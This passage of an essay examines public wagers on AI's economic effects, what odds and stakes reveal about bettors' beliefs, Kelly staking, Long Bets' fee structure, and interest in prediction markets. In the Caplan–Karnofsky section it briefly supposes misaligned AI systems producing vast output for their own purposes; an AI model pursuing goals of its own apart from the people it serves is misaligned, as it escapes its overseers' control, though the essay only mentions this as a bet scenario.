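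In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 AI experts and 89 superforecasters for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. As Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts, the groups read each other's arguments and could earn rewards for predicting each other's answers. The experts' median stayed at 25%, while the superforecasters' fell from 5% to 2.5%. In a later project, 22 people with opposing views each spent between 20 and 80 hours on the other side's case, and they did not converge either. Argument has done little to settle the disagreement about 15% growth, which is a good reason to bet on it. But MacAskill's side needs a 20% chance by 2033 to break even, and the typical AI expert in 2022 gave only slightly more than that for the rest of the century. The comparison is rough, because AI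 has advanced a great deal since 2022 and a single country can grow faster than the world.

If MacAskill's side lost a bet with a 15% threshold, we would learn little about how far below 15% growth had been. Moll would win if output per person grew by 2% a year, but also if it grew by 12% a year for seven years, which would more than double it. Growth of 12% would refute Moll and Imas's prediction that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely, and would astonish most economists. Moll and Imas think 4–5% is a much more reasonable baseline than double digits, and point out that even this would be massive. A second bet at 5% or 6% would help to show whether AI had sped up growth at all, which many economists and AI researchers disagree about.

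### Caplan and Karnofsky's bet on feast or famine

GDP may also not fully capture the benefits of AI, as Moll and Imas acknowledge. If a family stops paying an accountant $400 a year and gets equally good advice free from a chatbot, the family is better off but measured output falls. Statisticians measuring real growth also weight each product by its share of spending. Suppose AI-made goods and services account for a tenth of spending, and their output doubles in a year while everything else grows by 2%. Real GDP would rise by about 12%, so the fast-growth side would still not have won.

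Barnett and Sanders dealt with part of this problem by adding energy consumption as a second measure, since a huge robot economy would need energy even if its products never appeared in national accounts. According to Bet On It, Barnett wins $4,000 worth of shares if either world output or world energy consumption rises more than 30% above its previous yearly peak by January 2043, and otherwise loses $1,000 worth. Barnett's similar bet with Caplan covers only output.

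Caplan agreed to a much broader definition of output in a bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if inflation-adjusted world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000, so Karnofsky breaks even on average if he has a one-in-six chance of winning.

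To quadruple in 20 years, output must grow by an average of 7.2% a year. This is not necessarily easier than reaching 15%, because the growth has to last. If the world economy grew by 3% a year until 2040, it would then have to grow by about 26% a year for the remaining four years. Karnofsky believes he would have lost this bet in every previous 20-year period in history.

Output counts "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so if autonomous AIs were building large quantities of things in outer space, Caplan would include them even if official statistics did not. Karnofsky also has in mind misaligned AI systems that produce huge amounts for mysterious purposes of their own, without enriching people or attacking them. This flexibility means that someone has to estimate how much such production is worth. A structure that no human ever buys has no market price, and two reasonable economists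 might disagree about its value by a factor of ten.

Caplan judges the bet himself, although he is one of the two bettors. He wrote that he was humbled by Karnofsky's trust and would strive to deserve it. The wording gives Karnofsky some protection, because he wins if Caplan finds it plausible that output crossed one of the thresholds. If Caplan's best guess were that output had reached 3.5 times its 2024 level, but he also found four times plausible, he would have to pay if he judged honestly. Many people would still prefer an outside judge, especially as this bet leaves much more to the judge's discretion than a bet on a BEA figure would.

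Including famine fixes another problem with bets on growth. If AI caused a catastrophe in 2031 that wrecked the US economy, MacAskill's side would lose, even though AI had proved extremely powerful. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the economy dramatically but is undecided whether the change will be good or bad, so he needed a bet that covered both. But the terms don't require AI to be the cause. A nuclear war or a pandemic that halved world output would also win him the bet, and onlookers would have to work out whether his views on AI deserved any credit.

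If Karnofsky or Caplan dies or becomes incapacitated before 2044, neither side owes any money, but a substitute judge will still name an official winner. Caplan has chosen three substitutes, in order of priority. The first is the economist Alex Tabarrok, who sided with Moll in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), so he is probably closer to Caplan than to Karnofsky on the underlying question. By contrast, a death before 2043 cancels Caplan's whole bet with Barnett, and the public never finds out who won. Karnofsky and Caplan's terms are more useful to anyone using the bet to judge whose forecast was better, because they provide a verdict even when no money is owed.

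### DeBoer's limits for a normal economy

DeBoer tried to use official figures to capture upheaval in either direction. The LessWrong user zeshen copied out the 17 conditions, all of which must be true on February 14, 2029 for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, and real US GDP must be between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026. The S&P 500 share index must not have fallen by more than 60% or risen by more than 225%.

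These limits are very wide for someone who thinks the safest assumption is that tomorrow will be mostly like today. DeBoer could still win if productivity grew by 6% a year for three years while unemployment rose to 17%, though few people would call that economy normal. In a comment on Kling's post, deBoer explained that US unemployment had recently reached 15% for reasons unrelated to AI, and that it was difficult to find thresholds that an unrelated catastrophe would not cross. This concern is reasonable, but thresholds this wide also mean that deBoer could win even if AI caused considerable upheaval.

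One condition is much stricter than the rest, because deBoer loses if any single occupational category in the official US employment statistics loses half its jobs. Kling pointed out that some tiny subcategory might shrink from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. An obscure occupation could then decide a bet about the whole economy. zeshen agreed with deBoer on every condition except this one. Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning, but expected many or all of the benchmarks to be breached within six or eight years.

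### A bet on an AI market crash

A bet on company accounts can be settled sooner than one on the kind of growth MacAskill and Karnofsky are waiting for. In 2025 Remmelt, who wanted AI companies restricted, offered on the EA Forum to bet that the AI market would crash within the year. He asked for odds of 7:1 but had not decided what would count as a crash, such as a 40% slump in venture capital investment or a 30% slump in subscriptions to language models. Marcus Abramovitch thought Remmelt was wrong and offered to work out the details.

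Remmelt and Abramovitch extended the deadline to the end of 2026 and agreed to stake $5,000 and $25,000 respectively. Remmelt wins if at least two of the three figures below fall under their thresholds.

| Revenue | Crash if below | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, in 2025 or 2026 | $1.6 billion | $13 billion (2025) |
| Anthropic, in 2025 or 2026 | $400 million | $4 billion (2025) |
| Nvidia's data center business, in any quarter from Q3 2025 to Q4 2026 | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion (quarter to October 2026) |

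Remmelt breaks even if the chance of a crash is one in six. He had guessed a 40% chance for that year, but without a precise definition in mind, and said he would lower the figure once the bet used specific measures.

The bet is practically over, though the companies' final figures for the year are still missing. *After the AI Crash* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was eight times its threshold and Anthropic's was ten times. Nvidia makes most of the chips that run advanced AI, and NVIDIA (2025) reported data center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025. A year later it had more than doubled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The company expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, as Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) notes, and about 93% of its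 sales now come from data centers. For Remmelt to win, OpenAI's revenue would need to have fallen by 88% in 2026 and Anthropic's by 90%, while their main supplier's sales doubled.

The terms have two weaknesses that turned out to be harmless. They allow OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures to come from "credible reporting", which is weaker evidence than a government data series. "Q3 2025" is also ambiguous, because Nvidia's financial year runs almost a year ahead of the calendar, so it could mean the quarter that ended in October 2024. Data center revenue was already about $31 billion in that quarter. The bettors anticipated that Nvidia might rename or rearrange its reporting categories, and agreed to keep counting the same revenue if it did.

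Their thresholds were again far from the original disagreement. Nvidia's data center revenue would have had to fall by more than 70% from $31 billion to meet its threshold. Either of the slumps that Remmelt first mentioned could have happened without winning him the bet. This did not change the result, because all the evidence pointed to growth, and his forecast for 2025 and 2026 would have failed by any sensible measure of customer spending.

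A reader of Remmelt's offer suggested comparing AI companies with the rest of the market, so that an ordinary recession would not count as an AI crash. Remmelt didn't want this, because he hoped to give his winnings to people campaigning against AI companies, and a recession would weaken those companies too. His choice makes sense for a campaigner, but a test of the economics of AI should have included the comparison.

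Revenue also doesn't show whether the companies can pay for what they are building. *After the AI Crash* cites an estimate that the industry needs $2 trillion a year in revenue to justify its planned spending, more than 100 times the combined 2025 revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI expected to keep spending more cash than it earned until 2030. Remmelt had also predicted a crash within five years, and Abramovitch's win will not show whether that prediction was right.

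## What accepted odds reveal about belief

When Remmelt first offered to bet on an AI crash, he thought there was a 40% chance of one that year. The odds he eventually agreed on with Abramovitch would have suited anyone who put the chance above one in six, so someone who saw only the terms could not tell whether Remmelt thought the chance was 17% or 90%.

A bettor who wants only to gain money on average should accept any bet they think they have a better than break-even chance of winning. Accepting therefore sets a minimum for that bettor's estimate of their chance of winning, but no maximum. The terms suggest that Remmelt thought a crash was likelier than one in six and that Abramovitch thought it was less likely than that, but they don't show how far apart the two estimates were.

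The haggling before a bet can reveal more than the final odds. In 2014 the economist Yoram Bauman bet Caplan that global temperatures in 2015–2029 would average at least 0.05°C more than in the previous 15 years. According to Bauman's *2026 update on my global warming traffic light bet* (2026), Caplan asked for 2:1 odds and Bauman was confident enough to give 3:1, staking $1,000 against $333.33. Bauman then gave Tabarrok 5:1 on the same question. Bauman's break-even probability was 75% in the first bet and 83% in the second, though his view of the climate presumably hadn't changed in between. Caplan's was 25%, but his request for 2:1 suggests he thought his chance of winning was at least a third. A reader of Econlib recalled in 2020 that Caplan had indicated he expected to lose. He could expect that and still have good reason to bet, because someone with a 40% chance of winning should accept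 3:1 odds even though he will usually lose.

Beliefs can also change after the bet is made. In a comment on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt wrote that he had lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to a quarter and then to about an eighth. At an eighth, his expected loss is $1,250, but he is keeping his commitment.

### Brundage's 91% and Marcus's 9%

In the bet on ten tasks, Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000. He breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so accepting the bet suggests he is very confident that AI will manage eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus risks $2,000 to win $20,000, so he breaks even with a 9% chance of winning. Marcus could reasonably have taken the bet while thinking that Brundage was 85% likely to win.

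Marcus and Brundage added a note to their announcement advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which they said reflected Brundage's strong confidence. Taylor recorded Marcus's forecast of at most four tasks by the end of 2025, which is better evidence of his skepticism, although it concerns an earlier date than the bet does.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Brundage a 17% chance of winning, far below 91%. Anyone who agreed with them would have expected to lose about $16,000 on average by taking his side. Either Brundage strongly disagreed with them, or he had reasons to bet other than the money.

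The terms suggest that money was not either man's main reason for betting. Both have pledged to donate their own stakes whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 even if he wins. The winner gets only the right to choose the charity that receives the combined $22,000. Both men explain the pledge as a way of contributing to public discussion.

If both men would have given these sums to charity anyway, the pledge leaves the break-even probabilities unchanged but makes the bet effectively much smaller. Suppose Brundage thinks a dollar given to Marcus's charity does 90% as much good as a dollar given to his own. Losing then costs him the equivalent of $2,000, and winning gains him the equivalent of $200. The odds are still 10:1, but people tend to be less careful with $2,000 than with $20,000.

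### Good reasons to take a bad bet

People often accept odds that will lose them money on average. A homeowner might pay $1,000 a year to insure a $300,000 house because losing it would be a disaster, even if she believes the chance of it burning down that year is less than one in 300. Similarly, a translator might accept slightly unfavorable odds on a bet that AI will soon replace translators, because the winnings would arrive when she had lost her job.

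A reader of Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science described an emotional version of this, in which you bet on a candidate you dread so that you have some consolation if they win. Similarly, Remmelt wanted to fund campaigners against AI companies weakened by a crash, so he may have valued a dollar more if a crash happened. That would have given him a reason to bet even if he thought the chance of one was somewhat below one in six.

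A bettor may also have already risked a great deal on the same question outside the bet. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an AI safety researcher responded to the analyst Samo Burja, who had said on a podcast that he would bet against AGI arriving within five years. The researcher offered $1,000 against Burja's $100, which requires the same 91% confidence as Brundage's bet at a twentieth of the stake. The researcher couldn't afford more, having left a well-paid industry job three years earlier to work on AI safety. Giving up that salary is probably better evidence of conviction than the $1,000. But it doesn't imply 91% confidence, because even a modest chance of AGI soon could justify working on its safety.

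### What the size of a stake adds

Risk-averse people may turn down a bet that would gain them money on average, especially if the stake is large compared with their savings. A large stake can therefore reveal something about belief that the odds alone do not. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of their money gamblers should stake to make it grow as fast as possible over many bets.

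Suppose Ruth has $10,000 in savings and can stake any fraction *f* of it on the kitchen robot at 4:1. If she wins, her savings are multiplied by 1 + 4*f*, and if she loses, by 1 − *f*. With a probability *p* of winning, Kelly's rule maximizes the average logarithm of this multiple:

*p* log(1 + 4*f*) + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

The logarithm gives a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and it rules out staking everything unless Ruth is certain to win. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best fraction, which for any odds is

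*f* = (*p* − *p*₀)/(1 − *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the break-even probability, here 20%. If *p* is below *p*₀, she should stake nothing.

| Ruth's probability of winning | Kelly stake at 4:1 |
|---|---|
| 20% or less | nothing |
| 21% | $125 |
| 30% | $1,250 |
| 50% | $3,750 |
| 90% | $8,750 |

The odds are the same in every row. If Ruth staked $1,250, and Omar knew her savings and that she followed Kelly's rule, he could work out that she put the probability at 30%. He would infer just under 21% from her actual stake of $100.

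But that second inference would be a mistake, because most people stake far less on a public bet than Kelly's rule recommends. A Kelly bettor who was 90% sure of winning at Marcus's odds would stake 89% of their savings, so they would bet $2,000 if they had about $2,250. The opponent also limits the stake, since Omar has to put up four dollars for every one of Ruth's. A small stake is therefore compatible with almost any belief above the break-even probability. A large stake is stronger evidence of confidence, but it adds little in a case like Brundage's, where the break-even probability is already 91%. Even if he had staked half his savings, Kelly's rule would imply only that he was about 95% sure.

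Bauman suggested a more revealing bet, which Caplan declined. The stakes would have doubled every year until one side gave in, so Bauman's $1,000 would have become just over $1 million after ten doublings. Each year, after seeing the new temperature data, both men would have had to decide whether they still believed their forecasts enough to risk twice as much.

### Paying for attention

Publicity can be worth more to a bettor than the money. For someone who stakes *a* to win *b*, publicity worth *V* whether they win or lose lowers the break-even probability from *a*/(*a* + *b*) to (*a* − *V*)/(*a* + *b*). Leaving the pledge aside, if Brundage had valued the attention at $10,000, his break-even probability would have fallen from 91% to 45%. If he had valued it at $20,000, he would have broken even with no chance of winning.

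In 2024 Gregory Colbourn, who thinks AI may kill everyone within a few years, bet on human extinction. His opponent gave €10,000 to the campaign group PauseAI, and Colbourn promised to repay twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if he was still alive at the end of 2027. Critics pointed out that he could probably have borrowed the money more cheaply. One objected to people presenting a bet as a statement of belief when they expect to lose money on it but hope to gain publicity. The same critic thought the investor Balaji Srinivasan had made an even worse bet in 2023, that bitcoin would reach $1 million within 90 days. Srinivasan conceded early. If enough people bet for publicity, onlookers can't learn much about belief from the odds.

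Colbourn readily agreed that publicity was his main motive. He wanted to show how serious he was, and to challenge people who dismissed the danger to risk their own money. He would rather have bet against someone who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, because beating an opponent who already took the risk fairly seriously would impress fewer people. But he denied that he was deliberately losing money. He thought there was about an even chance that he would never have to repay, and he hoped his investments would more than double if he did have to. He also doubted that he could have borrowed much more cheaply elsewhere.

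The critics are right that the odds alone are weak evidence of Colbourn's probability. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 10% might pay as much for publicity as someone who put it at 50%, since a 10% chance of everyone dying would be terrible too. Colbourn's statement that the chance was about even is much better evidence of what he believed. The bet is evidence that he cared enough to risk a substantial sum, which is what he was trying to show. This seems a legitimate use of a bet when the bettor is open about it, and the critics' complaint is stronger against people who don't disclose such motives.

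### Choosing whom to bet against

The people who accept a bet are not a random sample of those who disagree with the bettor. Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science points out that an opponent may know something the bettor doesn't, and that their willingness to bet is information. If Omar accepts 4:1 odds, for example, Ruth should consider that he may have seen the robot drop a plate.

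Caplan has been very good at choosing opponents. A contributor to Econlib argued that winning his first 20 bets was extraordinary because most of them were at close to even odds. That is a good argument that he wasn't just lucky. But to have even a 50% chance of winning 23 bets in a row, a bettor needs about a 97% chance of winning each one, and an opponent who accepts anything near even odds on such a bet is making a very bad bet. Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science compares Caplan to a batter who knows which pitches to swing at, and one of its readers noted that he had never said how many bets he had turned down. Another mentioned an opponent who bet at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican presidential nomination when 14 candidates remained and Donald Trump was the front runner.

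Some of Caplan's opponents may not believe what their bets imply. Several of the stakes were small enough to make the bet a cheap way to make a statement. If the opponents weren't betting on their beliefs, Caplan's wins are less impressive because he wasn't beating sincere forecasts, though his own predictions were still right.

Caplan's explanation in *Why I Think I Win My Bets* fits this picture. He starts from long-run averages, treats the latest news as a distraction, and looks for people who take hyperbole literally. Before betting Cowen about unemployment, for example, he looked at the figures back to 1948 and assumed the future would resemble the past. Finding people who exaggerate is a skill, but it is less useful against a careful opponent such as Karnofsky. A reader of Econlib (2017) made the related objection that 14 wins on one subject would be much more impressive than one win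 on each of 14.

Caplan's method also has an obvious weakness on AI. He advises betting against people who think "this time it's different", which fails when they are right. In early 2023, after ChatGPT scored a D on his labor economics midterm, he bet Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm, as he reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. His climate bet has gone even worse. He and Tabarrok can win only if temperatures over 2026–2029 average about 1.24°C lower than over the previous 11 years.

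### Challenges nobody accepted

Refusing a bet can reveal that someone has exaggerated their confidence. One reader of Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science regularly asks people who call something certain to stake $100 against $10 on it. Most turn out to mean something closer to 70%. Anyone who was certain would be turning down a free $10 by refusing, although some might reasonably decide that $10 wasn't worth the trouble.

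This reasoning is much weaker when the person challenged is Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk wrote on Twitter that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't, and proposed five tests, of which AI would have to pass at least three for Musk to win. Wadhwa matched the money, and other experts brought the total to $500,000. The writer Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil and Kapor's. Musk had not replied when Wadhwa and Marcus published *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), in which they argued that he should either take the bet or admit that his pronouncements were off-the-cuff hunches.

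They also acknowledged that half a million dollars was "chump change" to him, which undermines their inference. If Musk was worth $200 billion, the stake was the equivalent of 25 cents to someone with $100,000. Few people would bother negotiating a bet that small, however sure they were of winning. Musk also had little reason to give critics more publicity. His silence is not evidence that they were right, either. In January 2025, the Metaculus forecast gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would come before 2030, so by then Musk would have been heavily favored to win the bet.

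Caplan draws a similar conclusion about people who fear extinction from AI. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet him in 2017 that the world would end by 2030, has "legions of disciples", but that nobody else had tried to make the same bet until Colbourn did. However, Colbourn's bet involved an initial payment of only $250, and many people who shared Yudkowsky's fears could have ignored an offer of that size because it would make no difference to their lives.

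Someone may also refuse a bet because it would not test their prediction. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that a set of metals would become cheaper, and won. As *Truth Serum* recounts, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets in 1995, and Simon refused them all. Critics accused him of lacking the courage of his convictions. Simon replied that he had predicted improvements in human well-being, which the new measures weren't really about. He compared himself to someone who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and is then asked to bet on the condition of the track. His objection was fair in principle, but a forecaster who rejects all of an opponent's measures should propose one of their own.

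Alexander countered deBoer's offer of a three-year bet with a ten-year one, according to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), a summary of an interview with deBoer. DeBoer called this a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The complaint would be justified if Alexander had predicted an economic upheaval within three years, but someone can consistently expect one within ten years but not within three. Kling holds roughly that view. He gives deBoer a 60% chance of winning but rejects his skepticism about AI.

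Traders in the play-money Manifold market *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* also put deBoer's chance at 60%. If Alexander agreed with that estimate, he would have lost $1,000 on average by taking the $5,000 bet at even odds. One Manifold user called the wager self-defeating because its conditions were so broad. When another replied, "so bet then", the first user declined on the grounds that deBoer could win during unprecedented economic growth and Alexander could win through layoffs in a single occupation. Better odds would not have resolved this objection, because neither result would settle the question.

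## What a long wait costs, and ways to settle sooner

Someone who accepts the odds and terms of a bet may still object to the wait. Karnofsky and Caplan's bet runs through 2044. If Caplan had to hand over $1,000 for 20 years that he could otherwise have invested at 7% a year, he would miss out on about $2,900 in returns. Most people who bet on AI avoid this cost by keeping their money until the bet is settled, as MacAskill and Moll are doing, but then each side has to rely on the other's promise to pay. If a third party holds the stakes, the cost of waiting depends on how it invests them and how much of the returns it keeps.

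### Long Bets

Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation website that hosts Kurzweil and Kapor's bet, collects both bettors' stakes at the start. Under *The Rules of Long Bets*, a person pays $50 to publish a prediction under their real name, with an argument for it. The subject must matter to society or science, and the prediction must run for at least two years. A challenger submits a counterargument, and if the predictor accepts the challenge, each side stakes the same amount, at least $200. The stakes are tax-deductible donations to the foundation, which invests them. The winner's chosen charity eventually receives both stakes and half of the investment growth, and the foundation keeps the other half. If the bettors disagree about who won, or one of them has died, the foundation decides.

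The foundation says it operates in a nation that "outlaws private gambling", which is presumably why the winnings go to charity. It insists on even odds because it thinks a simple win or loss makes people write clearer terms. But this rule would have excluded both Brundage's 10:1 bet and MacAskill's 4:1 bet. It also makes it harder for dissenters in general to bet on their views. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 when most people say 2% disagrees strongly with them, but at even odds should still bet against AGI. The two sides would have to choose a later date or an easier milestone, so that only one of them thinks the outcome is more likely than not.

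In *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (2019), the blogger Jeff Kaufman worked out how confident a bettor needs to be for a Long Bet to raise more money for charity than investing the stake in a donor-advised fund. Such a fund holds money that the donor has given away but not yet assigned to a charity. Suppose Kaufman bets $1,000 against someone who claims that horses will talk within ten years. If he wins, his charity gets the $2,000 in stakes and half the growth, about $2,967 at 7% a year. If he had put his $1,000 in a donor-advised fund, the charity would have got $1,967.

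For a bet of any length, let *g* be the factor by which invested money grows, which is (1 + *r*)^*T* for a yearly return *r* over *T* years. Two stakes of *S* earn growth of 2*S*(*g* − 1). The winner's charity gets the stakes and half of that growth:

2*S* + *S*(*g* − 1) = *S*(1 + *g*).

The donor-advised fund would have turned one stake into *Sg*. A bettor whose probability of winning is *p* therefore does better on average with the bet if *pS*(1 + *g*) > *Sg*, which means

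*p* > *g*/(1 + *g*).

At 7% a year, money grows by half in six years, so *g* is 1.5 and the bettor needs to be 60% confident. The required confidence rises to 75% for a 16-year bet and 90% for a 32-year bet. Kaufman also estimated that 99% confidence would be enough for 75 years, though the formula gives about 68 years. Kurzweil and Kapor's bet lasts nearly 28 years, so each of them would need to be about 87% sure of winning.

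In a 16-year bet at even odds, each side must be at least 75% sure of opposite outcomes, which makes it hard to find two people who should bet. In a discussion of Kaufman's post, one commenter suggested allowing unequal odds, and another correctly replied that the fee would still be the problem. The fee multiplies each side's break-even probability by 2*g*/(1 + *g*), which is about 1.5 after 16 years. At 4:1, Ruth would need to be 30% sure instead of 20%, and Omar would need to be 120% sure instead of 80%, which is impossible.

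Kaufman's formula assumes that the foundation takes its half of the growth when the bet ends. But the foundation's rules suggest that it takes its share during the bet, so the stakes would grow at 3.5% a year while money invested elsewhere grows at 7%. The difference is small over a few years but large over twenty. The table shows how confident a bettor must be, under several arrangements, for betting to be better than investing for charity at 7%.

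| Length of bet | Winner's charity gets all the growth | Foundation takes half at the end | Foundation takes half each year | Stakes grow at 3% a year | Stakes don't grow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 53% | 53% | 54% | 57% |
| 6 years | 50% | 60% | 61% | 63% | 75% |
| 10 years | 50% | 66% | 70% | 73% | 98% |
| 16 years | 50% | 75% | 85% | 92% | impossible |
| 32 years | 50% | 90% | impossible | impossible | impossible |

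Waiting costs nothing in the first arrangement, because both stakes stay fully invested and the winner's charity gets everything. Kaufman suggested something close to this in *Long Term Bets* (2019), where he offered to hold and invest other people's stakes himself. He calculated that on a 30-year bet, with 4% growth after inflation, the foundation would end up with 41% of all the money. In return, the foundation reviews the terms and settles disputes, which a friend might also do, and it will probably still exist in 30 years.

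A reader of *Long Bets by Confidence Level* objected that Kaufman had ignored what the opponent would otherwise do with the money. Suppose Ruth and Omar make a six-year Long Bet, and Ruth thinks a dollar does half as much good at Omar's charity as at hers. For the bet to be worthwhile, she needs only a 20% chance of winning if Omar would otherwise have spent his stake on a vacation, because the bet then brings new money to charity, but she needs an 80% chance if he would have invested it for his charity anyway. The same reader suspected that people make Long Bets at least as much for publicity as to direct money.

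The 3% column uses an assumption from the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who in 2017 considered raising money by betting against overconfident predictors on the site. At that rate, no bet longer than about 18 years is worth making, even for someone certain to win. In *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, Gwern counted only 29 bets in the site's first 15 years. The stakes in the unfinished bets totaled roughly $1.04 million, of which $1 million was in the investor Warren Buffett's bet that an index fund would outperform hedge funds. Even Buffett had kept the stakes out of the foundation's fund and invested them in a Treasury bond, then in his own company. Among the published predictions that had expired, more than three times as many were false as true, so betting against them should have been an easy way to make money. But predictors accepted few or none of Gwern's challenges, and Gwern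 recommended closing the site.

Kevin Kelly, who founded Long Bets with Stewart Brand, writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that its purpose is to encourage responsible prediction, long-term thinking and clearer reasoning. A bet can serve that purpose even if it earns less for charity than an index fund would. Still, 29 bets in 15 years is very few for a site meant to change how people make predictions.

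### How waiting distorts market prices

The cost of waiting can also distort prices in prediction markets. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) gives the example of a trader who sees a contract at 50 cents and thinks it has a 60% chance of paying $1. She expects to gain 10 cents whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years. But over five years, 50 cents in a bond paying 4% a year would earn about 11 cents at much less risk, so she has no reason to buy the contract.

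*Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) shows why a long wait often keeps away more traders on one side of a bet than the other, which can distort the price. Suppose traders want a 10% return to make up for the wait. If the price is 10 cents, a buyer must think the chance is above 11%. A seller has to put up the other 90 cents, so needs to get 99 cents back on average and must think the chance is below 1%. A skeptic who thinks the chance is 3% believes the contract is priced at more than three times its value, but still has no reason to bet against it. The price of an unlikely event therefore stays too high. For the same reason, the price of a likely event stays too low, so waiting pushes prices toward 50%.

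If traders want a return of 5% a year and have to hold their contracts for ten years, none of them should pay more than 61 cents even for a contract that is certain to pay $1, and none should sell one for less than 39 cents. A ten-year market on AGI would have to trade between those prices, whatever people believed. In practice, traders in long markets do deal at more extreme prices. Page and Clemen suggested that some enjoy gambling or want to influence the price, which is a reason to doubt its accuracy.

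Page and Clemen then tested their theory on more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting exchange. Events priced at 20% happened about 15% of the time, and events priced at 80% happened about 87% of the time. In political markets, the figures were about 11% and 93%. This bias toward 50% was stronger when a market had more than 100 days left. Traders could have earned an average of 9.6% by buying every contract priced above 50 cents and selling every contract priced below, but that would not have been worthwhile for anyone who wanted a yearly return of 25%.

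This is good evidence that prices were too close to 50%, but it doesn't show that impatience was the reason. Traders also usually know less about an event when it is further away, as Page and Clemen acknowledged. The longest of these markets ran for less than two years, so the study provides little direct evidence about a market on AI in 2040.

Maresca separated the effect of a long wait from that of poor information by simulating markets with AI traders running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Ten traders each received $10,000 and private evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. The event was four days away in some markets and two years away in others, with evidence of the same quality. The longer wait increased the average pricing error by only 0.72 percentage points, whereas an extension of an earlier theoretical model had predicted a bias of about 6 points. Paying interest removed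 about 83% of the effect on accuracy. It also raised the share of traders' wealth in the two-year markets from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in the four-day markets without interest.

These results suggest that the problem is smaller than Page and Clemen feared, at least over two years. But Maresca left out traders with a low tolerance for risk because they rarely took part in pilot runs, and cautious people are the most likely to avoid a real long-term market. AI traders may also be more rational than human ones. Nobody can check the result properly yet, because the major markets have paid interest only since October 2024.

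Kalshi began by paying 4.05% a year on both cash and open positions. The rate has since fallen to 3.5%, and users must be in the United States and keep an average balance of at least $250 to earn it. Polymarket was paying 4% in early 2026, but only on certain markets. These rates adequately compensate someone who would otherwise use a savings account, but not someone who would otherwise buy shares. Page and Clemen found a bias on Intrade even though it paid bank interest on balances over $20,000. The interest also depends on a position's current value, so waiting becomes more expensive as a dissenting forecast becomes less popular. A dissenter who paid $500 for contracts that have fallen to $250 earns interest on only $250.

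### Besiroglu's contract

Two people who disagree about 2046 may not want to wait until then. One side can concede early, as Barnett and Besiroglu did in their bet on AI milestones, but a bettor who still expects to win won't concede. *Tamay's Shortform* (Besiroglu, 2022) proposed a contract that would let people settle a long bet every few years at whatever odds they then believed.

Suppose Ruth bets that AGI will arrive by 2046 and Omar bets that it won't. She stakes $200 against his $800, which implies a 20% chance that she wins. Five years later, each privately tells a trusted friend the probability they now give AGI by 2046, and the friend announces both figures at once. Ruth says 50% and Omar says 20%. If they settle, they use the average, 35%. Ruth's side was worth $200 at the start and is now worth 35% of the $1,000 total, or $350, so Omar pays her $150. Besiroglu's wording doesn't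 make clear whether one of them can insist on settling or both have to agree.

Ruth could exaggerate to raise the average. If she believed 50% but reported 60%, she would gain another $50. To discourage this, Besiroglu would require both of them to accept new bets, on either side, at the odds they report. Omar could then make Ruth bet on AGI at 60%. She would expect to lose $100 on average if the new bet were $1,000, but only $20 if it were $200. Besiroglu suggested that the new bets should be "a non-trivial fraction" of the existing ones, but in this example the new bet would have to be at least $500, half the existing one, to cancel Ruth's gain from exaggerating.

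This is a problem if Ruth and Omar still disagree. Each will think the other's reported odds are a bargain, so Ruth will demand a new $500 bet at Omar's 20%, and Omar will demand one at Ruth's 50%. The table shows what Ruth then gains or loses.

| | AGI by 2046 | No AGI by 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement after five years | +$150 | +$150 |
| New bet at Omar's 20% | +$400 | −$100 |
| New bet at Ruth's 50% | +$250 | −$250 |
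| Total | +$800 | −$200 |

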